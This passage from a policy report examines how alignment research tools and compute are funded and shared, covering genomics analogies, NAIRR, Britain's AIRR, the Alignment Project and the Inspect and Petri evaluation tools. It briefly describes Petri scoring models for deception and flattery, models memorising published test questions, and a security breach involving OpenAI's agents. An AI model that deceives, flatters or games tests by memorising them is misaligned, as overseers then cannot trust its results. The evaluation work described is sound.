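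Quality is also easier to check in genomics. In 1997 the Bermuda group set a standard of at most one error in 10,000 letters for most sequence, and it proposed that centres exchange raw data and try to reassemble each other's results. These checks work because there is a correct sequence. Dictionaries vary with their random seeds, so a consortium couldn't write a similar test into a contract. A test for checkpoints and training data would be easier to write, because anyone can verify that a file is complete and unaltered.

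The drug companies' strongest motive for sharing data mostly doesn't apply to frontier labs either. Publishing an SNP prevented anyone from patenting it, but publishing a dictionary for an open model doesn't stop a rival from keeping its own model secret. A drug company can also give away gene sequences because it sells medicines, whereas a frontier lab sells the model itself.

Immediate release is riskier when the material can be misused. The genome project could publish its reference sequence daily because doing so exposed nobody to much harm. Data on identifiable patients carries more risk, and most data from genomic studies is now held in controlled-access databases, according to the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator. With AI, what is released can be dangerous in itself, as well as through what it reveals about people. Model weights have to be reviewed before release, and a 24-hour deadline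 would leave no time for that.

### What could still work

A consortium of AI companies would be most likely to succeed with materials that every lab needs and none sells, such as safety tests. SNP Consortium members hoped that regulators would trust markers that outsiders had checked, and AI companies might value public tests for the same reason if governments began to demand evidence of safety. Each company would also have reason to worry that a competitor's private test might become the standard. Releasing the tests publicly would also reduce the antitrust risk, as public release did for the drug companies. However, the consortium would have to keep some questions secret, because models can memorise published ones, as Qwen seems to have done with mathematics problems.

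The evidence on licences applies fairly well to alignment research because it concerns how researchers behave, and students in any field weigh the risk of legal trouble in much the same way when choosing a project. If the evidence from genes and mice is a guide, vague restrictions like those in Qwen-Scope's licence will mainly deter newcomers and people who might want to build a product. The company may never notice, because people don't report the projects they decide not to start.

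Public funders can copy the Fort Lauderdale agreement most directly. They can require release, as they did in genomics, and also pay for upkeep. Alignment research badly lacks money for upkeep, and the maintainer of TransformerLens had to raise funds a few months at a time. Government and industry already jointly fund Ai2's OMAI project.

UK Biobank's arrangement may suit closed models best. Several companies could pay a neutral host to prepare dictionaries or checkpoints for a retired model, have exclusive use of them for a while, and then let approved researchers use them on the host's machines. This would give the companies a return without requiring them to publish any weights. The exclusive period would have to be short, because in genomics a year's delay still affected what was known several years later, and AI moves faster. The first version of GPT-5 was available for 16 months, so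 a one-year head start on a current model would take up three-quarters of the time it was available.

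## Public programmes: what governments fund and what has been proposed

Governments fund AI research more often by paying for computing time, which researchers use as they choose, than by paying for a specific product, as they did when they paid laboratories to produce the Human Genome Project's data. They also award research grants, employ programmers who write free software and occasionally fund shared tools directly, as the National Science Foundation (NSF) does through Ai2's OMAI project and the National Deep Inference Fabric. Most of these programmes exist to speed up science or help the economy, so only part of the money reaches alignment research.

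| Programme | What it buys | Budget | Place of alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (US) | Access to computers, data and models | $35 million over five years for operations; partners supply the machines | One of several goals |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | Computing time | £250 million for the first stage | Not a named priority |
| OMAI (US) | Open models and their data | $152 million over five years, half of it from Nvidia | One use among many |
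| Alignment Project (led by the UK) | Research grants | £27 million, partly from companies | All of it |
| Inspect (UK) | Programmers' time | Part of the AI Security Institute's budget | Tests of what models can and will do |

### Computing time in the United States

NSF launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes it as a two-year trial that combined federal supercomputers, cloud credits from companies, datasets and trained models under a small NSF team. Nobody had promised to continue it after January 2026. According to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*, 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners backed the pilot by 2025. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams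 and educators in its first two and a half years.

The permanent version starts with an operations centre, for which NSF invited proposals on 2 September 2025 in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). On 1 September 2026, NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run the operations centre with a partner in Texas. The centre will build a single website for the whole resource, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply computers and data. Researchers apply for computing time instead of money, in what Granted describes as a monthly cycle.

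The $35 million is $7 million a year, less than a sixth of what an American computing department at the 90th percentile spends on research. It also can't fund research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The amount of computing the resource can offer therefore still depends on what agencies and companies contribute. In August 2026 NSF announced a separate $100 million programme of state and regional hubs, which should widen access.

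NAIRR's goals include advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust", but this goal comes after scientific discovery, training workers and making more use of existing resources. The successes CPS-VO mentions are in agriculture, drug discovery, cybersecurity and education. Alignment is probably a small part of the total.

### Computing time in Britain

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with one GPU. If they never stopped, they would supply

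5,448 × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ 48 million GPU hours a year

The government divides this time among several routes.

| Route | For | Most GPU hours per project |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers, especially first-time users | 10,000 in three months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 in three months |
| AI Open Access | Larger projects, mainly AI for science | 1,400,000 in six or twelve months |
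| Sovereign AI | Start-ups backed by a government venture fund | 1,000,000 |

A Gateway award would keep between four and five GPUs running non-stop for three months. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could already use nearly that many for days at a time, but the award lets researchers use many more at once. With 64 GPUs it would last six and a half days, enough to train Pythia's one-billion-parameter model twice. The largest Olmicro model took 21,500 GPU hours, or about a week on 128 newer chips, so anyone making something similar would need a route with larger awards.

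UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research, sets out the rules for Gateway in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Every two weeks, staff sort the applications into three tiers. They allocate computing time to the top tier first, partly by lottery and with priority for people who have never used AIRR. Any remaining time goes to the middle tier. Successful applicants should be able to start about a month after applying.

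Applicants for the larger route, described in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, review one another's proposals. Each receives up to five, and UKRI automatically rejects the application of anyone who misses the reviewing deadline. Applicants never score proposals that compete directly with their own, so they have nothing to gain from giving low scores. UKRI doesn't have to find reviewers, but an alignment project may be reviewed by people who work on fusion or new materials. The first criterion is fit with the priority areas, which are engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. An interpretability project might qualify under AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software tools. The government can pause a project to make room for something more urgent.

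*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an evaluation by the consultants London Economics, which the government published in November 2026. Researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects, and most users thought the benefits were worth the time it took to get access. Around two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. But a survey of users leaves out people whose applications failed, who are the most likely to complain about a shortage.

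London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity during the period it studied, but that demand was starting to reach the limits, particularly because of Sovereign AI. If 48 start-ups each used a million hours within a year, they would use all of Isambard-AI's capacity.

A second report, by the consultants Technopolis, predicts that demand for AI computing will grow roughly thirtyfold, from between 33 and 40 billion GPU hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. Isambard-AI could supply little more than a thousandth of the current demand. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of British demand for advanced computing, but that must refer to a different total. The 15% estimate may be too high, partly because the survey behind it probably reached too many people who already use the national machines.

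### How an alignment group got onto Isambard-AI

Alignment researchers use Isambard-AI, partly because the UK AI Security Institute can give them time on it. Geodesic Research, the small group behind Tice and colleagues' study of synthetic training text, trained language models from scratch there. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that positive stories about AI had a strong effect even when they made up only 0.1% of the training data. OpenAI has since used Geodesic's datasets in its own experiments, although research artifacts usually pass from frontier labs to small groups.

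A later Geodesic paper, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), credits the institute's grant of time on Isambard-AI with making the work possible. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the group API credits, which it used to generate training text and to have models judge the results. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports the group itself.

This arrangement bypasses the priority list in the open competition. It also lets one government body decide whether to admit a group that wants to train models for alignment research, and groups the institute doesn't know may find it harder to get in.

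### The Alignment Project

The institute also leads the largest public grant programme devoted to alignment described here, the Alignment Project. It opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026 new partners raised the total to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The other companies in the coalition supporting the project are Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Its public members include research funders in Britain and AI safety institutes in Canada and Australia. Several charities and investment funds also belong.

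The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research grants from 42 countries in six weeks, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then picked 60, a success rate of about 7.5%, compared with 19% at the US National Science Foundation in fiscal 2025. The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000.

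The institute describes three of the projects:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also keeps track of where its information came from and how far to trust it.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One of their questions is what a system should remember, since designers can make an AI forget something deliberately.
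- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Ordinary optimisers can produce good models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The new one is designed to follow a known probability distribution, which might let researchers steer training towards better-behaved models.

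Any of these could produce something other researchers can reuse, but none is mainly about supplying or maintaining tools. Canada's contribution is similar. The research organisation CIFAR chose four projects that draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics, with $165,000 for one year and the possibility of a second.

In February the UK AI Security Institute promised that applications for the next round of *The Alignment Project* would open in the summer. It now says on the project's website that a similar programme in 2026 is "unlikely", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

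### The American plan for interpretability

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a technology programme on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to lead it with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan argued that if nobody can explain why a model produced a particular output, it is hard to rely on the model in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake.

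The plan gave the programme no budget or deadline. It also recommended a lasting operation to run NAIRR, and NSF published a call for proposals for that operation within six weeks. That recommendation was easy to act on because the pilot already existed and a single agency was in charge. A new research programme shared among three agencies needs funding first. Interpretability is now one of NAIRR's goals, but interpretability researchers who get computing time through NAIRR still have to find their salaries elsewhere.

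### Inspect and Petri

The AI Security Institute also makes tools itself. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a program for testing language models, as free software. Each test has three parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that determines how the model tackles them, and a scorer that grades the result. In a hacking test, the solver might let the model type commands on an isolated computer, and the scorer would check whether the model had found a hidden password. Researchers can run the same test on another company's model by changing one setting. The institute develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, a small organisation that specialises in such software.

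In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an auditing tool it built on top of Inspect. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, such as an assistant that finds evidence of fraud at the company where it works. A model called the auditor then plays the user and invents whatever documents and tools the situation needs. The model under test responds over many turns, and a third model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other behaviour. Anthropic first tried Petri with 111 such descriptions on 14 models. Without a tool like this, a researcher would have to write each conversation by hand.

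Inspect is the clearest case here of a frontier lab building on a tool made by a public body. The institute has to test models from several competing companies, so it would have needed the software even if nobody else had used it. It also has the staff for such work, having recruited more than 100 technical people, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. TransformerLens, by contrast, depended on one part-time maintainer.

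The institute's needs also limit what it makes. Companies mostly let outsiders see only what their models write and do, and Inspect is designed mainly to evaluate that. Government testers have had less need for dictionaries or checkpoints. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes another evaluation tool, the newer Engineering Playbook, which the institute showed to partners from other governments in Seoul in July 2026.

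### Proposals that governments have not adopted

The best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Member states would pay for one public laboratory with enough computing power to build advanced models, and could make safety its main purpose. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimates that a European version would cost tens of billions of euros in its first three years. Physicists share CERN because nobody would build a second particle accelerator of that size to sell the results, but several companies already build frontier models. A public AI laboratory would have to keep spending to stay close to those companies, and would compete with them for staff, as Ai2 does.

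In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), the directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI favour a network of university centres on several continents that would share computing, data, models and staff, including the software engineers that universities usually lack. They don't estimate what it would cost. A network could start small and would be less vulnerable to one bad decision, but someone would have to decide which centre pays for the machines and who gets to use them.

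*Capability, control and growth*, by the British consultancy Public First, proposes a National Open-Source AI Institute that would cost about as much as Britain's National Quantum Technologies Programme, which began as a ten-year effort of about £1 billion. The estimated benefit from the extra research is up to £50 million. Unless that is a yearly figure, it is far below the cost, and the case for the institute depends on the "wider benefits" that Public First also expects. A much cheaper proposal is for the government to give British developers of open-source AI preferential access to AIRR, which already exists. The same idea would work for alignment research. Setting aside 2% of Isambard-AI would provide almost a million GPU hours a year, enough for about 95 Gateway projects, though other researchers would lose that time.

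Governments could also require companies to give researchers access, as Strauss and colleagues suggest for records of how people use chatbots. European law already makes the largest online platforms share some data with vetted researchers. Companies would bear most of the cost, and taxpayers would pay only for vetting researchers and enforcing the rule. Of these proposals, only this one would let outsiders study a frontier model that its owner prefers to keep closed. Extending the requirement from usage records to a model's internals would raise the problems of theft and trade secrets that make companies reluctant to offer that access voluntarily.

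### What public money does better, and where it falls short

The usual case for public funding is that a government isn't trying to sell a model and can pay for work that companies neglect. In an essay, Stanford HAI's directors add that companies have become less open, citing six-month embargoes on some Google DeepMind papers and Meta's deep cuts to its basic research group. Their argument has some merit, though Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope 2 suite less than two months after the essay appeared. A stronger concern is that outsiders had no say in that release and would have none if the company decided against a third suite.

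Public funding can also lapse or run late, which weakens the argument that it provides continuity. The NAIRR pilot's authorisation ended eight months before NSF announced a permanent centre, the Alignment Project's second round did not appear on time, and the grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric ends in 2028. However, public programmes publish their end dates, which gives users more warning than OpenAI gave when it withdrew Codex.

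Public money doesn't automatically reach neglected work either. Software maintenance is the obvious example, and most of these programmes don't fund it. UKRI lets research software engineers lead AIRR applications on the same terms as other researchers, which is unusual and welcome. But an AIRR award provides only computing time, and the maintainers of TransformerLens needed a salary. NAIRR's operations centre will pay people to write documentation and help users, but their job is to help researchers use NAIRR.

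Public programmes vary greatly in speed, though critics complain that they are slow. Alam (2025), in slides that draw on a talk by Christopher Woods, warns that annual calls for supercomputer time can leave research out of date before it starts. NSF took a year to get from its call for proposals to an operations centre. The Alignment Project awarded its first grants within seven months of opening, and Gateway aims for one month. London Economics called the speed at which AIRR was set up "remarkable", and the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* attributes it to an attempt to work more like industry.

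Public machines also fall behind. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a worldwide ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. In October UKRI replaced Dawn with a new machine, Zenith, on the Gateway route. Meta planned to buy 350,000 H100s in 2024, more than 60 times the number of chips in Isambard-AI. Isambard-AI is too small to train a competitor to the best closed models, but it is more than big enough for most of the experiments on Pythia, Olmo and Gemma.

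The remaining objection is that governments may pay for something a company was about to give away. If a public laboratory had begun training dictionaries for Gemma 2 when the model came out in June 2024, Gemma Scope would have made most of them redundant about a month later. This risk is lower for things companies have little reason to publish, such as training data, checkpoints from every stage of training, and repeat runs that show how much a dictionary depends on its random seed. A university could also use public computing time to test a company's release.

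### Gifts from companies

Companies contribute to almost every programme described here, so public funding has not made alignment researchers independent of them. How much this matters depends on the form of the contribution.

Donors have the least control when they give cash to a common fund. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, but the institute selects the projects. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports OpenAI's assurance that its contribution will not affect which projects are chosen. Applicants may still hesitate to propose a study that would embarrass a funder, and the next round would be smaller if OpenAI left. But no single departure would end the coalition, because it includes several companies, charities and governments.

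Cloud credits are more restrictive, because researchers must spend them with the donor. According to CIFAR, Amazon Web Services promised the Alignment Project up to £5 million in credits. Researchers can use rented GPUs to run any open-weight model and keep the results, so the main risk is that the credit runs out. The same is largely true of the grants in Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), which offer up to $50,000 in credit on the company's training service for safety research on open-weight models. Credits cost the donor less than their face value and introduce researchers to its product.

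API credits for a closed model create a stronger dependence, because researchers need the company's permission as well as its money and can lose access when it retires the model. Public GPUs let Geodesic train its models without a company's computers, but the group still relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for other steps.

Philanthropy isn't fully separate from the AI industry either, since a foundation can fund the industry's critics while its own budget depends on the industry. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's next wave of money depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. One of the groups it funds, Redwood Research, has a $36 million grant and investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents.

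Public funders could reduce the dependence on closed models without spending much. They could ask researchers who use a closed model as a judge to also score a sample of the same replies with an open-weight model, and to publish both sets of scores. Isambard-AI can run the open judge as well as train the models, and other groups could still use the open judge after the closed one is no longer available.
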